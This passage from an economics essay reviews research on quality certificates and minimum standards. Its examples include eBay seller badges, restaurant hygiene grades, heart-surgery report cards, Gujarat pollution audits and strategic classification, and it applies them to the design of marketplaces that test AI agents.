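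Also, the higher bar may not be the only cause of the results. Top Rated Sellers got a 20% discount on eBay's sales fee and a better position in search results, so the new badge was probably worth more as well as harder to earn. An operator that copied the stricter criteria without the rewards might see less improvement.

A market does not always need a higher bar. Hui gave the AEA the example of Uber, where passengers need a competent driver more than a superb one. A lower bar would encourage more mid-range drivers and make a missing badge a clearer warning. Many jobs for AI agents may be similar. A planner hiring an agent to schedule a meeting gains little from choosing the best one available, but it does need to avoid one that double-books.

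### Noise in the test

In February 2016 eBay changed the Top Rated Seller criteria again, this time mainly making the test less noisy. Until then, a seller could lose the badge over bad reviews and low star ratings, even if a courier's delay had caused them. eBay dropped most of these measures. It now counted the sales a seller had canceled and the complaints in which eBay found the seller at fault. It also used tracking data to check whether parcels went out on time.

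Hui, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, explain the effect with a simple model. A seller's score is its effort plus random noise, and it earns the badge if the score reaches the bar. The extra chance of passing from a little more effort is then

f((bar − effort) / σ) / σ

where σ is the typical size of the noise and f is the height of the standard bell curve, which peaks when effort exactly equals the bar. With a lot of noise, the curve is low and wide, and effort makes a small difference for everyone. With little noise, it is tall and narrow. Sellers near the bar then have a strong reason to try, but those comfortably above it have less reason to keep a safety margin. Reducing noise can therefore make some sellers work harder and others ease off.

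The study covered about 381,000 professional sellers across 336 categories. Within six months of the change, sellers had improved on the measures used for the new badge. Those just below the new bar improved much more than those just above it, as the model predicts when sellers can aim precisely.

The less noisy test had a drawback, because buyers care about more than cancellations and shipping times. *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (Sifat and Alam, 2026) summarizes the version of the study published in 2025, which found that the badge influenced buyers less in categories where the new measures predicted customer satisfaction less well. In terms of the effort condition, eBay widened the gap between a and b but may have lowered B in those categories.

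Noise also depends on how much evidence the gate uses. Hui, Jin and Liu simulate sellers who do everything right but get some undeserved complaints, under the old rule that allowed problems with no more than 2% of orders. A seller with 20 orders exceeds that limit with a single complaint. If 1% of orders bring an undeserved complaint, that seller earns the badge 82% of the time, while one with 2,000 orders almost always does. If the rate is 3%, the large seller almost never qualifies, but the small one still has a 54% chance. Good small sellers can therefore fail the test and bad ones can pass it, which gives both less reason to try.

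The gatekeeper that gives each summarizing agent a few test contracts faces the same difficulty. Suppose an agent gets 70% of contracts right, its owner could raise this to 90%, and the gate requires 80%. With five test contracts, the agent needs four correct answers. It passes 92% of the time if the owner improves it and 53% if not. If passing is worth $10, the owner should spend at most $3.90 on the improvement.

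With 50 test contracts and the same 80% requirement, the improved agent has a 99% chance of passing and the unimproved one has an 8% chance. Improvement is then worth up to $9.10 to the owner, more than twice as much as with the shorter test. If the operator required 49 correct answers out of 50, even the improved agent would pass only about 3% of the time, and the owner would have almost no reason to improve it. An operator that admits too many bad agents may therefore do better to test more thoroughly before it raises the bar.

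### An extra tier

One way to motivate sellers far from the bar is to add a second, lower one. *From High Bar to Uneven Bars* (Hui, Liu and Zhang, 2023) uses a field experiment on a large online marketplace that already certified its best sellers. The marketplace introduced a second certificate that was easier to earn and depended less on a seller's past record.

After the change, demand for good young sellers' products rose, and these sellers raised their quality and became more likely to eventually earn the top certificate. Before, a newcomer without a long record could not qualify however well it performed, so a and b were both close to zero. The new tier was one that newcomers could reach.

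But some established sellers, those who found the effort hard, gave up the top certificate and did less work to get the easier one. Suppose the top certificate is worth $10 and the new one $6, and a seller can get the new one without much effort. Trying for the top certificate used to bring in $10 more than not trying, and now brings in only $4 more. A seller who needs at least $5 to make the effort worthwhile would have tried before and will now stop.

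The overall effect on effort varied between markets and depended on how heavily certification relied on past records. This matters for a marketplace of AI agents, where many sellers may be new. A tier that an agent can earn by passing a thorough test, without a sales history, would give newcomers a reason to invest. The operator would want the top tier to offer much larger rewards, so that established sellers still aim for it.

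### Low expectations that come true

Instead of setting the same bar for everyone, a gatekeeper may set a higher one for sellers it has reason to distrust, such as those from an unknown developer. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) shows how a higher bar can create the difference in quality that seems to justify it.

In their model, employers choose workers for a demanding job. Workers can do the job only if they have paid for training, which costs some of them more than others. Employers cannot see who has trained, but they see an imperfect test result and each worker's group. The two groups are identical in ability and training costs.

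A worker's benefit from training is the value of getting the job multiplied by how much training raises the chance of getting it, which equals (a − b)B. Coate and Loury prove that this benefit is zero when the standard lets everyone or nobody through, with a single peak in between.

They illustrate the argument with a test whose result can be a pass, a fail or unclear. Suppose trained workers pass 40% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result, while untrained workers get an unclear result 20% of the time and otherwise fail. The job is worth $100 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly from $0 to $100. The employer loses four times as much by appointing an untrained worker as it gains by appointing a trained one, so it accepts an unclear result only if it is at least 80% sure the worker has trained.

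If employers believe that 80% of a group has trained, they expect 48 trained and 4 untrained workers out of every 100 to get unclear results. A worker with an unclear result then has a 92% chance of being trained, so employers accept that result. Trained workers therefore always get the job, while untrained workers get it 20% of the time. This makes training worth $80, so 80% of the group trains, as employers believed.

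Now suppose employers believe that only 40% of the other group has trained. They expect 24 trained and 12 untrained workers to have unclear results. That gives a worker with an unclear result only a 67% chance of being trained in their eyes, so they reject all of these workers. Trained workers then get the job 40% of the time and untrained workers never do. This makes training worth only $40, so 40% of the group trains. The employers' belief is again correct, but only because they rejected everyone with an unclear result.

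Everyone in this situation has the facts right, and an employer that studied its records would find that the second group really was less likely to be trained. One employer could not fix this alone, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. Workers in that group get fewer good jobs, and employers have fewer trained people to choose from.

An AI gatekeeper that learns from past results could create the same problem. If unknown developers' agents have performed badly, it may require more evidence from them, and those developers may decide that improving their agents isn't worth the money. The next round of data would then support the stricter standard. Unlike a single employer, a large marketplace can affect how much sellers invest through its own rules, so it could lower the bar for a group on a trial basis and see whether quality rises.

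Lowering the bar far enough to produce equal pass rates can backfire. Coate and Loury consider a rule that makes employers give the demanding job to both groups at the same rate. In some cases this removes the difference in training between the groups. In others, employers keep their low opinion of one group and meet the target by accepting workers from that group who failed the test.

With the numbers above, if the second group is a small part of the workforce, employers end up giving the job to three quarters of its workers who fail. A worker in that group who skips training then still has an 80% chance of getting the job, so training is worth only $20. The share of the group that trains falls from 40% to 20%, although the group now gets as many of the good jobs as the other group.

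Coate and Loury note that a simpler rule, treating workers with equal test results equally, would work in their model. Both groups would then have the same reason to train. They set this rule aside because a regulator cannot see everything an employer knew when deciding. An automated gate makes the rule easier to enforce, since an auditor with access to the system could submit the same test results under a different developer's name and check whether the decision changes.

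## Evidence from graded restaurants, hospitals and audited factories

A minimum standard gives sellers a reason to improve only if its test measures real quality and the tester reports the result honestly. Governments have set such standards for restaurants, heart surgery and factory pollution. In all three cases, researchers could compare the official scores with outcome data that the scorers did not produce.

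| | Los Angeles restaurants | New York and Pennsylvania hospitals | Gujarat factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the gate measured | Hygiene violations | Deaths after bypass surgery | Air and water pollution |
| Who measured it | County inspectors | State agencies | Private auditors |
| Who paid them | The county | The state | The factory |
| Independent outcome | Hospital admissions for food poisoning | Health of all elderly heart attack patients | Repeat measurements by outside teams |

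### Restaurants in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, county inspectors began giving each restaurant a card showing its grade: A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, B for the 80s and C for the 70s. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing the score instead of a letter. Each city in the county decided whether its restaurants had to display the card, and by the end of 1998 about 80% of restaurants were in cities that required it.

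Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined restaurant inspection results with sales tax records and hospital admissions. The average inspection score rose from about 75 to 90, mostly because the scoring rules changed. A change in July 1997 added about 8 points, and another in March 1998 added about 2. Jin and Leslie credited compulsory grade cards with the remaining 4.4 points, a gain of 5.3%.

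Customers responded to the cards. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. When restaurants had to display their cards, revenue rose by 5.7% for those with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. For an average restaurant, moving from a B to an A was worth about $13,000 a year in revenue.

The higher scores could still be due to more lenient inspectors. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. These inspectors worked for the county and had no obvious stake in the grade, so a gatekeeper may become lenient simply because the result now matters more to those being assessed.

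To check for real improvement, Jin and Leslie examined defects that are hard for an inspector to overlook, such as poor ventilation or broken washbasins, because the next inspector would notice them too. Points lost for these defects fell by 19%. Scores rose by about the same amount when they excluded restaurants that seemed to have closed during 1998, so the improvement did not come from bad restaurants going out of business.

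The study's best-known finding was that compulsory grade cards cut hospital admissions for food poisoning in Los Angeles by about 20%. Some of this could have been sorting, with customers moving to cleaner restaurants. Jin and Leslie estimated the extent of that movement from each restaurant's revenue and concluded that it could not explain the whole fall. Their estimates also implied that eating at home had become safer by about as much as eating out, which they attributed to supermarkets receiving grade cards too. In hindsight, the similar improvement at home seems a reason to doubt that the cards caused the fall, because a safer food supply would have produced the same pattern.

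#### The salmonella outbreak

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) grew out of plans for a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. The researchers had assumed the 20% figure was right, but found that hospital admissions varied too much to detect even an effect of that size. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data back to 1983 and collected decades of reports of confirmed illnesses.

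The longer records showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which struck the south of the state and peaked around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's data began. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Cases then fell across Southern California for the rest of the decade, as egg producers brought in testing and vaccination. In 1998, when Los Angeles County introduced the cards, salmonella cases fell by 20% there and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

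Ho and colleagues then ran the original calculation as if the other nine counties of Southern California had introduced cards in 1998. None of them had, but the calculation showed an effect as large as the one in Los Angeles.

They also found that the statistical model wrongly applied a single trend to admissions outside Los Angeles for food poisoning and for other digestive illnesses. Food poisoning admissions there fell while admissions for the other illnesses rose, so using one trend for both exaggerated the effect of the cards.

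Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that admissions fell markedly in Los Angeles compared with central and Northern California, but not compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards had made food safer across the whole region, which would make the neighboring counties an unfair comparison.

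The other side answered within the year. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, quote Jin and Leslie as accepting that results from the corrected model are "more trustworthy." That leaves the choice of comparison region, which decides the result:

| Los Angeles compared with | Years | Estimated effect of compulsory cards on admissions | Statistically significant? |
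|---|---|---|---|
| All the rest of California | 1995–1999 | −18% | Yes |
| Central and Northern California | 1993–1999 | −22% | Yes |
| The rest of Southern California | 1995–1999 | 0% | No |

The first two estimates also depend on which illnesses count as food poisoning. Adding campylobacter, a common infection that the original study left out, shrinks them to about −10% and −13%, neither of which is statistically significant. Jin and Leslie objected that campylobacter rarely causes outbreaks in restaurants. Handan-Nader and Ho cited research attributing nearly half of confirmed cases to restaurant meals.

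The outbreak seems a much better explanation than a regional benefit from the cards. When Handan-Nader and Ho added data from 1993 and 1994, they found that Los Angeles and the north of the state were already on different paths before 1998. San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles, so few of its residents' meals can have come from Los Angeles kitchens. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. The decline appeared throughout the region at once, but if the cards had caused it, it should have started in Los Angeles and spread outward.

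There is no longer good evidence that the cards improved health, though they could have had a modest benefit. The margin of error in the comparison with Southern California runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. Customers paid attention to the cards, and restaurants earned higher scores through some mixture of real repairs and generous marking.

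#### Grades in other cities

The Seattle trial went ahead and gave a clearer answer. King County, which includes Seattle, had to introduce its ratings everywhere in 2017, so researchers could not leave any restaurants unrated. They divided the county into four areas with similar histories of illness and randomized the order in which the areas received ratings. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) reports no appreciable effect on food poisoning, hospital admissions or how restaurants handled food. According to Handan-Nader and Ho, the trial had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illness.

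The researchers also had a separate team, trained by the federal Food and Drug Administration, observe restaurants for 18 months without grading them. A comparison of the team's records with the official ones suggested that, once ratings began, county inspectors became less likely to cite critical violations for the same practices. Someone with only the official records could have mistaken fewer citations for better hygiene.

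Firestone and Hedberg found in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (2018) that after New York City introduced letter grades in 2010, salmonella infections there fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. The city changed its fines, training and frequency of inspection at the same time, so the letters may not have caused the decline. A second comparison has the same problem as in Los Angeles, because infections fell by 8.8% a year in the city and by 7.5% a year in the surrounding counties, which did not have the program. Firestone and Hedberg suggest that commuters benefited from cleaner city restaurants. That is more plausible for Manhattan, whose population nearly doubles during the workday, than for San Diego, but a regional cause would produce the same pattern.

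Grades may do little for health because inspection scores are a poor guide to danger. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) examined 167,574 inspections in Tennessee. Restaurants that had outbreaks scored no differently, on average, from those that did not. Individual inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92. In Los Angeles, a 69 falls below a C and a 92 earns an A. Owners graded this way have good reason to want a higher score, but they can be much less confident that safer cooking will raise it.

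### Heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around a blocked artery. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because a surgeon who treats the sickest patients will have more deaths.

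The adjustment can only use what is in the records, and a surgeon who has examined the patient usually knows more. Suppose the formula predicts that 4% of diabetic patients will die, but the true risk is 2% with mild diabetes and 6% with severe diabetes. A surgeon who operates on equal numbers of each will lose 4%, as predicted. One who turns away the severe cases will lose 2% and appear twice as good, without treating anyone better.

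Weak surgeons have the strongest incentive to turn away sick patients. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, point out that if good and bad surgeons differ mainly in their results with very ill patients, a bad surgeon can hide poor skill by operating on healthier people. Even a good surgeon may avoid risky cases, because a few unlucky deaths among a small number of patients can ruin the surgeon's reputation.

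Earlier studies of New York found large improvements, but most counted only patients who had the operation. If surgeons refuse the sickest patients, the death rate among those they operate on can fall while more people die overall. Dranove and colleagues therefore followed elderly Americans hospitalized with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Heart attacks are emergencies, and patients almost always stay at the hospital they first reach, so hospitals have little chance to choose among them.

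They measured how ill patients had been by what hospitals had spent on them in the previous year:

| Change in prior hospital spending, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% |

The health of heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but in the two states with report cards, surgeons shifted toward operating on healthier patients. In a fuller analysis that adjusted for differences between hospitals, bypass patients in those states became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill relative to patients elsewhere. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

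Surgeons also did more bypasses. A heart attack patient's chance of having one within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 13%, and the whole increase was among healthier patients. Patients waited longer for treatment, and hospitals did fewer angioplasties, an alternative that opens the artery with a balloon. Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run.

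The one benefit they found was that severely ill patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which probably gave better care. Bypass patients admitted to those hospitals were about as ill as before, while those admitted to other hospitals were 11% to 17% less ill. Better matching can raise quality even if no hospital improves or gains business overall. A planner could get the same benefit by sending its hardest contracts to its most reliable agent.

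Only two states had such report cards, so anything else that changed in their hospitals could have affected the results. The data also end in 1994, which may be too early to show slow improvements in surgical technique.

Later evidence is more favorable to report cards. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a post on the blog Healthcare Economist, concludes from the work of Dranove and colleagues and a 2012 study by Chen and Meinecke that public report cards lead to both patient selection and better care. The claim of better care is hard to reconcile with the worse health that Dranove and colleagues found. Jonathan Kolstad's *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (2013), a study of Pennsylvania's surgeons, offers stronger evidence that report cards improve care. Surgeons responded about four times as strongly to learning how their results compared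 with their colleagues' as they did to the prospect of winning or losing patients. Professional pride may therefore have influenced them more than market pressure did. A company that rents out a contract-reading agent might not respond in the same way.

The same kind of selection can happen in an agent marketplace if sellers can decline jobs. An agent that refuses long or badly drafted contracts will have a better success rate than one that accepts every job. The operator can guard against this by recording the outcome of every job buyers request, including those that several agents refused.

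### Factories in Gujarat

The inspectors in Los Angeles were sometimes too generous, but restaurants did not choose or pay them. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors knew that they might lose a client if they reported honestly.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants over two years. Roughly half the plants, chosen at random, continued as before. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

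- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no say.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other teams to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

The old system had largely failed. Auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from smokestacks, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% were.

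Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from selecting more honest people.

An independent survey after the experiment found that plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by about 0.21 standard deviations. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The experiment assigned the new audits at random, so the two groups should have been alike at the start. The difference in pollution is therefore much better evidence of an improvement effect than anything from the restaurants or hospitals.

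Nobody had tightened the legal limit on emissions. The old audits largely failed the effort condition, because a plant could pass whether or not it cleaned up and so gained almost nothing by cleaning up. Honest audits made the result depend on the plant's actual emissions.

We can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed, because the plants got them all together. Random assignment might achieve little if nobody repeated the measurements, for example, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee could save money by inventing the numbers. A marketplace that wants the same result would be safest copying all the changes.

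### What a certifier gains by revealing

A certifier can be honest and still tell buyers very little, as Alessandro Lizzeri showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999). In his model, a single certifier can measure every seller's quality perfectly. It announces a fee and a rule for what it will reveal, and it keeps to the rule. Sellers know their own quality and decide whether to pay.

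Suppose that sellers' quality is worth between $0 and $10 to buyers, with all values equally common. If the certificate requires quality worth at least $6, certified sellers average $8 and the rest average $3. The certificate raises a seller's price by $5, so the certifier can charge up to $5, and 40% of sellers will pay. If the certificate requires only $2, the averages are $6 and $1. The certificate still raises the price by $5, but 80% of sellers will pay.

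| Bar | Price with certificate | Price without | Highest fee | Sellers who pay | Income per 100 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $8 | $3 | $5 | 40% | $200 |
| $2 | $6 | $1 | $5 | 80% | $400 |
| $0 | $5 | $0 | $5 | 100% | $500 |

The certifier earns the most by setting no minimum standard. Every seller then buys a certificate, because buyers would assume that a seller without one was worthless. Buyers learn nothing from the certificate, and the certifier collects everything that sellers earn. If it published each seller's exact quality instead, its best fee would be $2.50, only the better half of sellers would pay, and it would earn far less, $125.

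Lizzeri's general result is that a certifier with no competitors reveals only whether quality is above some minimal standard. This keeps out products that buyers would be better off without, but it does not distinguish adequate products from excellent ones. The sellers in his model cannot change their quality, but if they could, such a low standard would give them little reason to improve it.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, but Gujarat's many competing auditors revealed almost nothing. In the model, certifiers keep to their announced rule, and buyers know it. In Gujarat, the regulator could not tell an honest audit from a false one, so auditors could compete for clients by being lenient. More choice of certifier is therefore likely to help only if someone checks the certifiers' work.

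### Who checks the auditors of AI agents

The same problem arises when a company that sells an AI agent hires an evaluator to test it. The evaluator wants to be hired again, and the buyers who rely on its attestation have no say in which evaluator is hired.

One remedy is strict liability, which legal scholars have proposed for auditors in financial markets. The auditor would pay for harm from anything it wrongly approved, even if it had worked carefully. This would give the auditor a strong reason to find faults, but strict liability is a poor fit for AI agents. If a carefully tested agent still had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss, the auditor would need to charge at least $10,000 to cover that risk, which is more than many small developers could afford. The auditor might also have to pay for harm caused by changes in the agent's behavior after the test.

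Holding auditors liable only for careless work would be cheaper, but a court would need a standard for careful work. Financial auditors have detailed professional standards. There is much less agreement on how to test an AI agent, so an auditor could defend almost any method as reasonable.

Accreditation is an alternative that applies before harm occurs. A public authority decides who may act as an auditor, and checks their competence and independence. The European Union does this with notified bodies, private organizations that assess medical devices and other products before sale, including some high-risk AI systems. Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors and forbid obvious conflicts of interest, but the manufacturer usually still chooses and pays the notified body, which is the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced.

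Auditors could also publish their methods and the overall distribution of their results, along with a short certificate for each agent. This would make some kinds of leniency easy to spot. Pollution readings crowded just below the legal limit, or hygiene scores bunched at exactly 90, look suspicious even to someone who hasn't inspected the factories or kitchens.

An agent marketplace can go further than most regulators because every seller already has to deal with it. It could fund evaluations from a small charge on each sale, assign evaluators at random, have a second evaluator repeat some of the tests, and require evaluators to stake money on their attestations. Repeating a test on an agent costs much less than repeating one on a factory's smokestack, provided the agent has not changed since the first test.

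But the operator has its own reasons to be lenient. If it earns a commission on every sale, it loses income when a seller fails the tests, while a bad summary that no customer notices costs it nothing. Assigning evaluators at random protects them from pressure by sellers, but the marketplace that pays them can still pressure them. To prevent this, someone outside the marketplace, such as a regulator or a group of large buyers, would need to choose which tests to repeat and see the results before the operator does.

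## Published criteria and feedback: help to improve or help to game

Even an honest evaluator gives sellers the wrong incentive if raising their scores is easier than improving their work. A seller that fails a test needs to know why before it can fix the problem, but the gatekeeper's explanation may also show it how to pass without fixing anything.

### Strategic classification

A classifier is a rule that uses measured features to sort cases into groups, such as "admit" and "reject." Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, studied what happens when people know the rule and can change their features. In their example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do better. If it admits children on that basis, parents can buy many books and leave them unread.

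Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant can then change their features, and will do so if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. Jury wants to judge people by their original features, because in this model the changes never make anyone better.

Jury's best response is to allow for the changes in advance. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, a book costs $1, and admission is worth $50 to a family. If the school sets the bar at 100 books, every family with more than 50 will buy enough to reach it. If it sets the bar at 150, only families with more than 100 will find it worth buying the rest. The school then admits the children it wanted, but many of their parents have had to buy books that nobody reads.

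This only works if Jury knows roughly how much someone gives up, in effort or benefit, by changing each feature. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of sending it. Their classifier accounted for such differences and beat a standard one, even when spammers gamed only a little and the estimates of what they gave up were somewhat wrong. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) applied a similar idea in a large field experiment in Kenya, described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. Rules that accounted for how hard each behavior was to manipulate outperformed standard ones.

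Methods like these help a gate sort participants accurately, but they aren't designed to make them better. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) argues that treating every response as manipulation is often too restrictive, because an action that changes a feature can also improve the real outcome, as might happen if some of the children read the books.

### Effort that improves and effort that games

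Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model a person who can raise their score by improving or by gaming the evaluation. The person divides a limited amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator cannot see the activities, only features such as test scores, which both honest and dishonest effort can raise. The evaluator decides how to combine the features into a final score, and the person then does whatever raises that score the most.

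Suppose a marketplace tests agents that summarize contracts, and some of the test questions have leaked. An hour of improving an agent's accuracy adds 2 points to its score, while an hour of drilling it on the leaked questions adds 3. If only the test score counts, the agent's owner will drill it on the leaked questions instead of making it more accurate.

Now suppose the marketplace adds customer ratings. An hour spent on accuracy also adds 2 points to the ratings, because customers like correct summaries. An hour spent making the summaries sound more confident adds 3 points to the ratings but nothing to the test score.

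| An hour spent on | Test score | Customer rating | Final score if both count equally | Final score if the test counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Drilling | +3 | 0 | +1.5 | +2.4 |
| Confident tone | 0 | +3 | +1.5 | +0.6 |

With equal weights, the owner does best by working on accuracy, even though working on accuracy is not the fastest way to raise either score. This holds whenever the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the total. If the test counts for more than two thirds, the owner goes back to drilling.

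If gaming is easy enough, no choice of weights will get the owner to work on accuracy. Suppose an hour of work on accuracy adds 2 points to each of two scores, while an hour of drilling adds 5 points to one and an hour of work on a confident tone adds 5 points to the other. The owner can get the same scores from 24 minutes of drilling and 24 minutes of work on tone, then use the remaining 12 minutes to raise them further. The owner therefore gains by switching under any rule that rewards higher scores.

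In this example, some scoring rule can make accuracy the best choice only if

2 / (points per hour from drilling) + 2 / (points per hour from tone) ≥ 1

The left-hand side is how many hours of gaming it takes to match an hour of honest work. It is 1.33 when the tricks add 3 points and 0.8 when they add 5. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this result. They also show that if any rule that rewards higher feature values can induce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too. An operator whose sellers are gaming the score therefore gains little from a cleverer formula and should look for something else to measure.

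The new measure works only if drilling on the leaked questions doesn't raise it too. If the marketplace replaced customer ratings with another test based on the same questions, an hour of drilling would add 3 points to each score and would raise the total more than an hour spent on accuracy, however the two scores were weighted.

Repeated testing also helps. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes an extension of the model by Harris and colleagues, in which real improvements last from one round to the next but participants have to repeat any gaming. This lets the evaluator encourage a wider range of good behavior. If the marketplace uses only the test but gives it twice, with new questions each time, an hour spent on accuracy adds 2 points in each round, or 4 in total, while an hour of drilling adds 3 points once.

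But some gains from gaming last as long as gains from real improvement. If an owner gives an agent a more confident tone, the agent will keep it in every later round. Retesting therefore protects better against memorized answers than against a misleading style.

### Knowing what causes quality

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the evaluator knows which activities it wants to encourage and how each one affects the features. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) show why a designer needs this knowledge in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*.

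They give the example of a software company that favors job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Past records may show that contributors are better engineers, perhaps because contributing teaches people to program well. In that case, rewarding contributions will produce better engineers. But it may be that good engineers like to contribute, and then rewarding contributions would lead people to contribute more without becoming better at their jobs.

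Miller and colleagues prove that any method that can reliably design rules for improvement could also be used to work out cause and effect. Suppose applicants can change only their open-source contributions, and a company uses the method to look for a rule that will raise their skill. If the method finds one, contributing must cause skill, and if it shows that no such rule exists, contributing does not. Past records alone generally cannot settle that question, so they are not enough to design such a rule. The proof assumes that people can always improve an outcome by changing one of its causes. Miller and colleagues conclude only that designers are unlikely to succeed without some causal reasoning, not that such rules are impossible.

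A marketplace could easily make the software company's mistake. Suppose agents that cite clause numbers in their summaries make fewer errors. Looking up the clause may make an agent read it properly, or careful developers may be more likely to add citations. If the second explanation is right, a gate that rewards citations will increase citations without reducing errors. This is easier to test with agents than with engineers, because the operator can run one agent on the same contracts with and without an instruction to cite clauses, then count the errors.

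A test score can be a good criterion even though it is a result of quality rather than a cause. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based only on such results can induce improvement if the easiest way to change the result involves changing its cause. The operator should aim for a test that sellers find easier to pass honestly than to game.

### Advice for rejected sellers

Algorithmic recourse means helping people reverse an unfavorable decision by an algorithm. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) divides this into explaining why the algorithm rejected someone and recommending what they can do about it. The usual method is to find the easiest change that would reverse the decision.

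König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, point out that the easiest way to change an algorithm's decision may be to game it. They imagine a hospital that uses an algorithm to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops, which would hide the symptom without making the visitor less infectious. Vaccination would reduce the actual risk of Covid. König and colleagues therefore recommend only actions likely to improve the real outcome, and they adjust the algorithm so that it recognizes the improvement.

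If the hospital promised to accept anyone who followed the cough-drop advice, it would commit itself to wrong decisions. Without that promise, it might update its algorithm and turn away visitors who had followed the advice. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in lending. An applicant might open dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. If many applicants do this, the accounts stop predicting who will repay, and the advice stops working once the lender retrains its model. In the paper's experiments with credit data, taking causes into account reduced the incentive to game. Both methods depend on knowing the causes.

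Even good advice can fail when places are limited. Suppose a marketplace shows buyers only the five best agents, and the fifth has a score of 82. The operator tells the other 35 that they need 82 to be listed. If ten of them reach it, most will still miss out because the score needed will have risen. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, proposes choosing both who receives advice and what score to recommend to account for this. In his experiments, personal targets could make the advice more reliable but required more of the people who followed it. A common target was generally the better compromise when low or moderate reliability was enough. A marketplace that admits everyone above a fixed score avoids the problem, since one seller's success doesn't push another out.

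The possibility of gaming changes the effort condition, (a − b)B > e. The alternative to improving is no longer to do nothing, so b has to be the chance of passing by gaming, and e the extra cost of improving instead. Suppose passing is worth $10. These invented figures show how disclosure might affect a seller whose agent has failed:

| What the seller learns | Chance of passing if it improves (a) | Chance if it games (b) | Highest extra cost worth paying to improve |
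|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it failed | 0.4 | 0.2 | $2.00 |
| The kind of mistake it made | 0.8 | 0.3 | $5.00 |
| The test questions and answers | 0.95 | 0.9 | $0.50 |

The most useful feedback describes the problem without revealing the next test. For example, a marketplace might tell a seller that its agent often confuses who indemnifies whom. The seller is then less likely to spend money fixing the wrong fault than if it learned only that it had failed, and it has no answers to memorize.

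### Secret tests, new questions and limits on retries

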